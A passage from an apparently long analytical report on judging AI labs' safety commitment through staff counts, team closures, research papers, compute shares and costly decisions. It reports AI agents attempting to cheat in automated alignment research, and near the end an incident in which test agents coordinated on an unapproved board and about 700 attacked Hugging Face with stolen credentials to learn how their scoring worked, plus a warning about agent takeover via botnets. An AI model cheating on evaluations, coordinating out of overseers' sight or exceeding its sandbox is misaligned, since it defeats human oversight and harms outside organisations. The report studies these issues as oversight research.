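| + content moderators | 480 | 12% | Not technical |

The same lab can truthfully report any figure from 2 to 14 percent. Dividing all 480 people by the number of technical staff would give 24 percent, but that would be a mistake because 200 of the 480 are not technical staff.

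Which groups to include depends on the harm. Someone worried about losing control of future models should look mainly at alignment staff and the engineers who monitor and contain agents. Moderators matter more to someone worried about abusive images, but many companies hire them through contractors, and those moderators may be missing from both the safety total and the total number of employees. Policy staff are the hardest group to classify, because the same job title can cover someone who drafts safety rules and someone who lobbies against them.

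Whether safety staff are counted as a share of all employees or of technical staff matters most when a company is growing quickly. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and engineers, 100 of them on safety, and then hires 1,000 salespeople. Safety staff fall from 10 to 5 percent of all employees, although the lab has taken nobody off safety work. Their share of technical staff stays at 10 percent. That share would also be the better measure for comparing a lab that sells its own products with one whose parent company sells them, but labs rarely publish how many technical staff they have.

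### When a lab closes a safety team

Nobody has repeated the same count of safety staff at regular intervals, so what happens to particular teams is often the only sign of whether safety work is growing or shrinking. A headline about a "dissolved" team could describe a reorganisation, in which people do much the same work under a different manager, or a cut, in which the people leave or the duties end.

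OpenAI has closed several such teams since 2024, beginning with Superalignment. Its AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led that work, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that the team's economists would move to the company's new chief economist and the rest would join other teams. He was also handing some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. Rosie Campbell, a member of AGI Readiness, left soon afterwards and gave the team's closure as one of her reasons.

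In February 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment as well. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team's six or seven members had moved to other parts of the company and that Achiam had become chief futurist. OpenAI described the change as routine. Much of the team's work had been explaining the company's mission to staff and the public, so OpenAI probably lost little safety research by closing it.

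Each of these changes looks more like a reorganisation than a cut, because most of the people kept jobs at OpenAI. But the projects that Brundage handed over lost their second team within about 16 months. A company can keep every employee and still lose track of a duty, especially when no product team needs the work. To show that this hasn't happened, OpenAI would have to name who now advises its leaders on readiness for AGI.

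Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team in January 2024, according to Wired. The team had reviewed new projects against Google's published AI principles. Because that job moved to the company's trust and safety group, this is closer to a plain reorganisation, although the move may have changed reviewers' power to block a project.

Meta kept most of its Responsible AI team when it split the team up in 2023. But in October 2025 it laid off employees who reviewed products for risks, mainly to privacy, and said that automated checks could take over much of the routine work. Whether giving part of their work to software reduced safety depends on how well the software works, which outsiders can't check.

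Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, made the clearest cut when it eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 members in 2020. Platformer reported that Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in a 2022 reorganisation, leaving about seven, and laid off the rest in March 2023. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules that the team had helped designers follow, and said that its overall investment in the area was growing.

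### Anthropic's transfers in 2026

Labs also move people into safety work, and Anthropic did so at least twice in 2026. In early April, its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also rotated from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

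Anthropic published this on 31 August, in a post about incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' computer systems. The engineers had moved months before those incidents came to light, so the move was not a response to them. Anthropic says it moved them because its Mythos model had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers and because its own use of agents had outgrown its controls.

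Fortune (2026) describes the 150 engineers as moving to security work, but Anthropic's list is broader and includes reliability. Reliability usually means keeping a service running, which most definitions of safety would leave out. The move was also temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

Amodei announced the second round on 30 November. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying that "dozens" of employees had already been reassigned and "over 100 more" would follow. Mathur adds that the second group includes some of the company's senior technical team leaders, whom a company would be unlikely to reassign just for show. But "dozens" could mean 30 people or 90.

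Anthropic's workforce, the total needed to judge these transfers, grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the company's filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

| Group | People | Approximate share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff, Glass.ai's estimate, March | 119 | 4.0% of 3,000 |
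| Product engineers redirected from April | 150 | 5.0% of 3,000 |
| Second group in the November announcement | More than 100 | At least 1.9% of 5,300 |

The three figures can't be added together to show that Anthropic has tripled its safety staff, because most of the 150 had probably gone back to product work by the summer, and some of them may have moved again in November. The 119 is also an outsider's estimate that Anthropic disputes, while the other two figures are the company's own.

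How long people work on safety matters as much as how many do. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, they contributed 37.5 years of work (150 × 0.25). The April effort was large while it lasted, but even if all of it counts as safety work, it added only about a third to what the permanent staff of 119 does in a year.

The company's growth also makes the November transfer smaller relative to the workforce. Had Anthropic's safety staff stayed at 119 while the workforce reached 5,300, their share would have dropped to 2.2 percent. Adding 100 people would bring it back to 4.1 percent, almost exactly its level in the spring. With another 50 for the "dozens" who had already moved, it would be 5.1 percent. Anthropic has surely hired safety staff since March, so the real share is probably higher. But an outsider can't tell from the announcement alone whether the safety staff grew faster than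 the rest of the company or only kept pace with it.

The comparison is more useful for testing Anthropic's complaint that Glass.ai overlooked safety work in ordinary teams. From April, Anthropic had more product engineers on security and related work than the total safety staff Glass.ai had found there. A search for safety job titles would have missed nearly all of these engineers, which supports Anthropic's point. But they had to set aside their normal work for this, so reducing risks from advanced AI was evidently not their job in March. Glass.ai would have been right to leave them out then.

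The best follow-up would be to count how many of the people transferred in November still work on safety in mid-2027. Anthropic could publish that number without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Counting papers

Published research offers a second measure, which doesn't depend on job titles. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. To qualify, a paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed one of the companies as an affiliation. The researchers checked the websites by hand, used a program to search a large preprint server for relevant titles, and assigned each paper to the single category that fitted best.

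They found 80 papers in 31 months, or between two and three a month from the three companies together.

| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how people's feedback trains models | 31 |
| Interpreting a model's internal workings | 19 |
| Making models robust to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Studying whether models seek power | 3 |
| Making models honest | 3 |
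| Designing systems that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Building small examples of misaligned models to study | 1 |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The first two areas account for 50 of the 80 papers. Human feedback also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company would have a reason to study it even if it cared little about catastrophe. Delaney and colleagues asked whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They identified three areas where they found few or no papers and expected little extra commercial incentive in future: small examples of misaligned models, interacting systems, and safety by design. They suggested that governments, philanthropists or universities might have to support these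 areas.

Safety research with no commercial use is better evidence of commitment than research that also improves a product, so an outsider may learn more from the mix of topics than from the total number of papers. Delaney and colleagues did not count the companies' other research, so their paper count can't be used to calculate the share devoted to safety. Paper counts also measure effort poorly, since one paper may take two people a month and another may take twenty people a year.

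The largest bias comes from work that never appears as a paper. A company may worry that a result would help attackers or help competitors build better models, and sometimes the researchers don't want to spend weeks writing it up. These reasons affect some areas more than others. Interpretability is fairly harmless to publish, while a detailed account of how a safeguard works can help people break it. Interpretability may therefore make up less of the work than its 24 percent of the papers suggests, and robustness may make up more than its 13 percent.

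Companies also publish research in other forms. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, for example, has published work on finding flaws in a model's character before release and on making test scenarios harder to tell from real use. Delaney and colleagues left out research shared only in these forms. The first version of their study also missed some papers that its own rules should have included, because of an error in their code.

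In mid-2024, the sample included no papers from the three companies on controlling models that might be misaligned. Two years later, monitoring and containing agents had become one of the main kinds of safety work, so the 2024 distribution of papers is a poor guide to what the labs do now.

### When AI agents do the research

Judging a lab's safety research by its staff count assumes that the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to the amount of research. A study Anthropic published in August 2026 makes this doubtful. Anthropic gave its Claude models ten kinds of alignment failure to reduce, including deception, privacy violations, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, used it to train another model, tested the result and tried again.

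Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. For example, a method that raises a model's score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75 percent of the gap. Across the ten failures, Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. The rules excluded methods that damaged the trained model's general abilities. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

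Anthropic also asked 28 human safety researchers to devise methods, with up to eight hours each. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while the proposals of six experienced researchers averaged 20 percent. Claude had an advantage because it made more than 150 attempts in a single run, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The best methods were also much closer, with Claude's doing 20 percent better than the best human one. Anthropic accepts that this isn't a direct comparison, and thinks agents could be useful for finding promising methods that people then refine.

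A test closer to real production used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65 percent of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's normal training, reached 72 percent. If results like these hold up, a lab could do much more of this kind of work without increasing its headcount.

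The study is decent evidence that agents can improve existing methods quickly, but little evidence that they can replace the people who notice a new problem or work out how to measure it. It covered failures that already have benchmarks, and the agents mostly refined known ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used one published technique. The results also call for caution because Anthropic sells the model it was testing and the study did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

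Agents are changing capability research too. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Code is a crude measure of useful work, but the increase is large enough that output no longer has a fixed relationship to the number of engineers.

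AI agents can make safety's share of a lab's work larger or smaller than its share of the staff. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers, so safety has 10 percent of the staff. If agents make each capability researcher as productive as ten people and each safety researcher only as productive as two, safety's share of the work is 200 out of 9,200, or 2.2 percent. With the multipliers reversed, it is 1,000 out of 2,800, or 36 percent. The staff list is the same in both cases. The difference comes from how many agents each group can run and how well they work, which depends partly on how much compute the lab gives each group.

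The number of people available still limits some of the work, especially checking. In the August study, another Claude model reviewed about 1,600 records of the agents' research and found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4 percent). People have to decide whether to trust that model's review, particularly if later models get better at hiding what they do.

Anthropic had already run short of human review capacity in its ordinary training. Its models learn by earning rewards in simulated tasks called training environments. Automated monitors flag environments that seem faulty, and a person then has to judge each case. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were accumulating faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed a warning as a false alarm, which left a flawed environment in use for longer. If a lab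 relies on agents, outsiders may learn more from how many people review such warnings, and how many warnings await a decision, than from the total number of safety staff.

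## What the share of computing power given to safety shows

Outsiders can count a lab's staff from career profiles, but they have no similar way to count its chips. Still, compute may be the better measure as AI agents take over more of the research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that can go to research, customers or its own internal needs. Anthropic adds that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. When compute is short, the share given to safety reflects a choice between safety and other uses.

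The public evidence on these choices is mainly a promise OpenAI made in 2023 and one week of figures Anthropic released in 2026.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise was much more specific than most lab statements about safety, and it looked expensive.

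The team lasted ten months. Just after it ended, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with its work, who all said that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received far less, through an ordinary compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but the sources said that senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

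The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. According to one source, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the team's shortage of compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the removal and never returned to work after Altman came back. The sources described him as the only team member with enough influence inside the company to win arguments about compute. One person disputed this account and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

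If the five sources are right, a public promise depended on one executive's standing with his colleagues. The other source's account would reflect worse on OpenAI, because it means the company was failing to keep it even while its chief scientist was leading the team. Both accounts could be partly true, since a shortage can begin early and then get worse.

The six sources can't be treated as independent. The team had only about 25 people at the end, so the sources probably knew one another and may have shared a grievance. All six stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity. But their account fits Leike's public complaint when he resigned, and OpenAI could have used its allocation records to rebut them. The team therefore probably received much less than a fifth.

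OpenAI disbanded the team when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. A later New Yorker investigation found that the team had received only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". He said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which doesn't address the share of compute given to safety.

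The age of the hardware matters because a team's share of a company's chips can differ from its share of the computing power. If a team has 2 of the company's 100 chips, and each of the other 98 is three times as fast, the team has 2 / (2 + 98 × 3) = 0.7 percent of the computing power.

### How the wording decided the amount

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give safety a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", which excluded anything it secured later. Many people remembered the promise as a fifth of everything the company would use. The gap between the two amounts grows quickly at a company that keeps buying chips.

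The schedule was unclear as well. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

For example, if OpenAI's compute triples every year, its use over the four years would be 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, for a total of 40. The tripling is an assumption, but fast growth is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing capacity, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier.

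If the team gets 20 percent of the first year's level in each of the four years, it receives 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 times that level, which is 2 percent of the four-year total. If it gets 5 percent each year, it receives 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 times that level, or 0.5 percent of the total. A fifth of the four-year total would have been 8 times the first year's level.

| Assumed yearly growth | Total over four years | Team's share at "20% each year" | Team's share at "5% a year" |
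|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20% | 5% |
| Doubling | 15 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Tripling | 40 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Quadrupling | 85 | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The longer OpenAI waited, the smaller the share of its yearly computing it needed to keep the pledge. If its computing tripled every year, the company could deliver the whole 0.8 by setting aside 11 days of the fourth year's computing, or the smaller amount by setting aside three. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI promised the computing to the effort rather than to a particular team, so it could still claim to have kept the pledge by counting alignment research elsewhere in the company.

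The New Yorker's figure is ambiguous for the same reason. If it describes a share of OpenAI's compute after that compute had tripled since the pledge, a team with 5 percent of the July 2023 level would have had 1.7 percent of the new total. That is within the reported range and would exactly meet a pledge of "5% a year". So the reports show that OpenAI fell far short of what most readers took the pledge to mean, but they don't prove that it broke the narrowest version.

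That defence doesn't help OpenAI much. The company wrote the sentence and could have told its own researchers what it meant. A company that intended to hand over a fifth of its compute would have needed a schedule, if only to plan its other work without those chips. By Kahn's account, OpenAI also kept refusing requests from a team whose work it had called vital. In CSET's terms for costly signals, OpenAI appeared to tie its hands but left itself free to decide later what the promise required.

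The episode is fairly strong evidence that safety research of this kind ranked below other uses of compute at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. A lab committed to safety might also have refused some of the requests, for instance if it thought other safety projects were more useful. But such a lab would be less likely to set its own target, miss it by so much and not publicly explain the change.

The pledge also shows how much a team's share of compute can differ from its share of staff. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023, so a team of 25 was about 3 percent of the company. With a fifth of the compute, each member would have had more than six times the company average. Someone looking only at headcount would have badly underestimated the plan's ambition and missed the team's eventual shortage of compute.

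### Anthropic's sample week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026, gives the share of AI research compute that goes to safety work. It also covers how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs and how well the company oversees its agents. In a sample week in July, the safety share was about 6 percent, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out, it was 12 percent.

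News reports differ on what these numbers describe. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that between 6 and 12 percent of the computing went to "safety monitoring". Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) instead gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) also gives 6 percent as the share for safety work, but describes the 12 percent as the share of research compute used by AI-driven work, whether or not it concerned safety.

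Soni and Infobae are probably right, because they agree on both numbers and Anthropic measures oversight of its agents separately from compute allocation. "Safety monitoring" therefore looks like a loose paraphrase of research and testing. However, Infobae's examples don't show whether Anthropic included the compute that its agent monitors use.

If the AI-driven work is part of the same research total, it used at most half of Anthropic's research compute that week. Had it used more, the 12 percent of it that went to safety would exceed the 6 percent of all research compute that did. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the rest was 4 percent, because 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6. Safety's larger share of AI-driven compute could mean that safety researchers rely more on agents than other researchers do. It could also arise because the largest training runs use huge amounts of compute, count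 as capability research and are not yet directed by agents.

Anthropic calls its figures conservative. According to Soni, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. But Anthropic defined the categories, chose the week and did the counting itself. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and verify such numbers.

One week is a small sample when a single training run can occupy much of a lab's hardware. Suppose research uses 100 units of compute, with 6 on safety and 40 on one large training run. If the run ends and its chips are used to serve customers for a week, research falls to 60 units and the safety share rises from 6 to 10 percent, even though safety research still uses 6 units. Soni reports that Anthropic will publish the measurements regularly. A year of them would be much more useful than the July figure, particularly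 if they covered the weeks before and after the November staff transfers.

Even with these limits, the 6 percent figure shows that safety is not Anthropic's top priority if "top priority" means getting the most resources. But a company could also mean that it chooses safety when safety conflicts with another goal, and a share of compute can't show whether it does.

OpenAI has reported that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute use, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent that OpenAI promised in 2023, which was for research. An overhead of 20 percent means 20 extra units for every 100 units of monitored work, so monitoring would take 20 / 120 = 17 percent of OpenAI's compute if it monitored everything, and 5 / 105 = 5 percent if it monitored only a quarter of its work.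 The monitoring is still some evidence of commitment, because at that scale it takes chips from other uses.

### Estimating safety's share of all compute

Safety's share of research compute excludes the chips that serve customers. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus contained no figure for safety research, so outsiders have to estimate safety's share of all the computing the company runs.

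By Gan's reading of one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, serving paying customers takes at most 27 percent of what the lab spends on compute, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. The lab is almost certainly Anthropic, whose prospectus Gan quotes elsewhere in the paper. Applying the July share to that 73 percent gives

0.06 × 0.73 = 0.044,

or about 4 percent of all compute. That is roughly $44 million of every $1 billion that Anthropic spends on compute. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

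- The week in July was typical of the year.
- All compute outside paying customers counts as AI research. Some of it is really internal use, such as employees running Claude for office work. If internal use took a tenth, the estimate would fall from 4.4 to 3.9 percent.
- Safety teams pay the same price for computing power as everyone else. If they used older and cheaper chips, their share of spending would be smaller than their share of chip time.
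- None of the compute that serves customers goes to safety. This is false, because Anthropic runs classifiers on customers' requests and answers.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, includes an example of what a lab's public disclosure might look like. In the example, classifiers take 4 percent of all compute, non-capability research takes another 4 percent, and capability research takes 64 percent. Non-capability research is then 4 / 68 = 6 percent of the research total, the same as Anthropic's figure for July. If Anthropic's classifiers used as much as those in the example, safety would take about 8 percent of its compute. But the example's figures are illustrative, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the real number.

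These estimates allow a rough comparison with OpenAI's promise. Under the tripling assumption, "20% each year" came to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute over four years. Anthropic's 4 percent would be about twice that. Anthropic may therefore do more than OpenAI once promised, even though its 6 percent figure is lower than OpenAI's 20 percent.

### Why it is hard to say which compute is for safety

A lab may train a model to stop and ask before it deletes a user's files. This training makes the model safer, and customers will also pay more for the model. Both purposes are real, so the company could label the same computing power as safety or as product development.

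Gan cites research showing that large amounts of compute are detectable, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. It is harder for outsiders to tell safety research from capability research, because the two differ in what the researchers hope to learn and how the company later uses the result.

The share of computing power a lab reports for safety can depend more on how it counts mixed projects than on how much safety work it does. A lab might use 6 percent of its research compute purely for safety, 80 percent purely for capabilities, and 14 percent on projects that serve both equally. If it counts the mixed projects as capability research, as Anthropic did, it reports 6 percent. If it splits them evenly, it reports 13 percent, and if it counts them all as safety, it reports 20 percent. The lab could honestly report any of these figures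 if it stated its rule.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that labs use to improve capabilities. This requires a definition of capability work that is simple enough for experts to agree on and that still applies when companies rename or redesign projects to avoid it. Counting everything a lab does as capability work would meet those requirements, but it would leave labs no room to shift compute towards safety. So they propose exceptions, including one for narrowly defined safety work. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research escape the limit.

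That preference makes sense for a legal limit, where a company gains by hiding capability research. As a way to judge commitment, it gives too little credit to a lab whose researchers build safety into ordinary training. A strict rule is probably still better for comparing labs, because companies ranked by safety share have a reason to relabel mixed projects as safety work, and a strict rule gives them less room to do so.

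Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computing as negligible. This is reasonable if the aim is to slow AI progress, but it would leave out a good deal of safety work. According to Infobae, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic also said a share of compute can't directly represent a company's whole safety effort.

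Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents depends on staff as well as computing power. According to IT之家, an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. With more chips, the system could flag more records, but Anthropic would need more staff to read them. If Anthropic doubled the number of reviewers, it might catch more misbehaviour without any visible change in its compute figures.

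A lab's safety share may therefore be low simply because safety work needs little compute. Outsiders could test this explanation by finding out how often the lab refuses its safety teams' requests for compute. If the teams get everything they ask for and still use only 6 percent, the explanation is plausible. It fails at OpenAI, because the Superalignment team kept asking for more. The test isn't perfect, since researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking, and a lab could hire only people whose projects need few chips. But outsiders would still learn more about a lab's priorities from a count of granted and refused requests than from a more precise figure for its safety share.

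### What share would be enough

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues urged that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites the proposal as one of several attempts to set such a share. Anthropic's 6 percent would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third.

The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" covers more than preventing catastrophe. Suppose a lab spends $80 million on research compute and $20 million on researchers, and safety gets 6 percent of the compute and 15 percent of the salaries. Safety then gets $4.8 million + $3 million = $7.8 million, or 7.8 percent of the budget, which is slightly more than its share of compute but still far below a third.

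According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. Larsen and Dean illustrate the general idea with the example of moving compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Safety and other non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
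| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100 percent, presumably because of rounding. After the change, non-capability research is 11 / 30 = 37 percent of all research, which would satisfy a one-third rule applied to compute. But most of the increase in that share comes from cutting capability research. If capability research had stayed at 64 percent of compute, the same 11 percent for safety would be only 15 percent of research. A lab can reach a third by doing much more safety research, much less capability research, or some of each, and these options have very different consequences for the speed of AI development.

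Larsen and Dean mainly want to slow that development. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They think this delay most likely would not prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to put a more durable policy in place. Their plan depends on companies disclosing how they use compute and on auditors checking what they disclose. Lifland (2026) sets out this proposal at length in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

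### Gan's model of who should pay

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where extra safety compute should come from. A lab can take it from its customers or from capability research. In the model the lab divides its compute among three uses, so that

x + s + i = 1,

where x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. The starting point is 50 percent for capabilities, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. The 5 percent is an assumption that Gan feeds into the model. It is neither a measurement of what labs do nor an estimate of what they should do, and its closeness to the 4 percent estimated for Anthropic doesn't make it a recommended level.

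In the model, AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months at full speed. The lab's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share supports twice as much safety research after half a year. OpenAI's 2023 pledge instead tied the amount for safety to a fixed level of compute, so the pledged amount became a smaller share as OpenAI's total compute grew.

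Capability research speeds up with compute, but less than proportionally. In the main version, its speed is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving its share reduces its speed to 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of what it was.

The risk in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Some of this risk accumulates with every month that a powerful AI system is in use, and some comes with each increase in capability, however long that increase takes. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. Slowing capability research reduces risk by giving that knowledge more time to grow before stronger systems arrive, but it also adds risk by exposing people for longer to the systems they already have.

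A regulator then tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe under two limits. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, a limit that stands in for the risk that a rival overtakes the lab.

Gan finds that taking compute from customers and spending much of it on safety early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14. Early spending works better because the knowledge it produces protects people for more of the period, and because compute is more valuable to customers later, when the models are better. At this budget, also cutting capability research improved the result by less than one percentage point under the best rule Gan tested.

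Whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the research chips once the period ends. If those chips can serve customers right away, customers benefit a lot from the period ending sooner, so it is better to take compute from them now than to delay the end. If the chips are poorly suited to serving customers, a delay hurts customers less, and capability research should give up some compute as well.

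The balance also shifts when a lab already puts most of its compute into capability research, because taking some away then causes less delay. Gan puts the turning point at a research share of about 64 percent, and argues that a lab is above it if at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. By that argument, Anthropic should slow its capability research to fund extra safety research.

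The gap between those two numbers is smaller than it looks, because the compute not used to serve paying customers includes safety research and internal use. If the 73 percent figure is right, subtracting the estimated 4 percent for safety leaves 69 percent. If internal use takes more than another 5 percent of all compute, capability research falls below the turning point. Anthropic's true figure may be higher than 73 percent, so Gan could still be right, but supporting that conclusion requires a breakdown that separates capability research from other uses.

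Gan warns that the probabilities describe a scenario built on judgements about risk and are not estimates of real danger. The paper also models one lab at a time and treats competition only as a deadline. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, then checked the output. This makes an independent replication more valuable, especially because the paper is about how companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, should spend their compute.

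The model does not identify a share that would be enough, and in its main scenario the regulator's policy still leaves a 51 percent chance of catastrophe. But the model is relevant to whether governments should set a minimum share before anyone knows which safety methods work. Among the rules Gan tested, committing early to constant shares has little downside, provided that safety research does not also advance capabilities. When it does, the right allocation depends on the size of the overlap, which labs and their critics find hardest to measure.

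## What decisions that cost the company show

Decisions to delay a model or turn down a customer for safety reasons help show whether a lab puts safety first when it conflicts with something else the lab wants, because the lab has to give something up. Labs have also made the opposite choice, dropping a promise or working against a law that had become inconvenient. The share of staff or compute a lab devotes to safety can't show how it handles such conflicts.

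### Four tests for a decision

Four questions help to judge how much a decision reveals about a lab's commitment to safety:

- Cost: how much money, speed or market position did the lab expect to lose?
- Reversal: could the lab undo the decision without outsiders noticing?
- Timing: did the lab decide before or after outside pressure?
- Commercial motive: would a lab that cared only about profit have done the same?

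A lab's restraint is strong evidence of commitment if it was expensive, would be hard to undo in secret, came before anyone demanded it and made little sense for a lab that only wanted profit. Dropping a promise looks worst when the promise was expensive to keep, the lab dropped it quietly and without being forced to, and a lab that only wanted profit would have done the same.

The commercial question is the hardest to answer, partly because labs say that safety attracts customers. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, a lab with no interest in preventing catastrophe would still do a lot of safety work.

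### Mythos, before the summer's incidents

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it offered the model only to selected partners, for defending computer systems. It put models of this class on general sale in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei says, in a reply to a critic reprinted by Mowshowitz, that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational".

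Anthropic probably gave up less than the four months Amodei counts. He starts from February, when Anthropic first had such models, but any lab needs some weeks of testing before a release. The clearest loss is the roughly two months from April to June, when Anthropic was already supplying the model to partners but declined to sell it to anyone else. The restriction also did not fully work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's sceptical essay about Anthropic, says an unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement. That reflects more on Anthropic's security than on its willingness to lose sales.

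Restricting Mythos passes the first three tests and probably the fourth. Anthropic couldn't have ended the restriction in secret, because a general release is public, and it can't recover the lost months. It acted about three months before the incident that made caution popular across the industry. A lab that only wanted profit would also have had some reasons to hold back, such as the publicity Marcus describes and the fear of blame for a customer's cyberattack, but it would have had less reason to keep waiting while rivals caught up.

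### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

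The attack did little economic damage. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He urged every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

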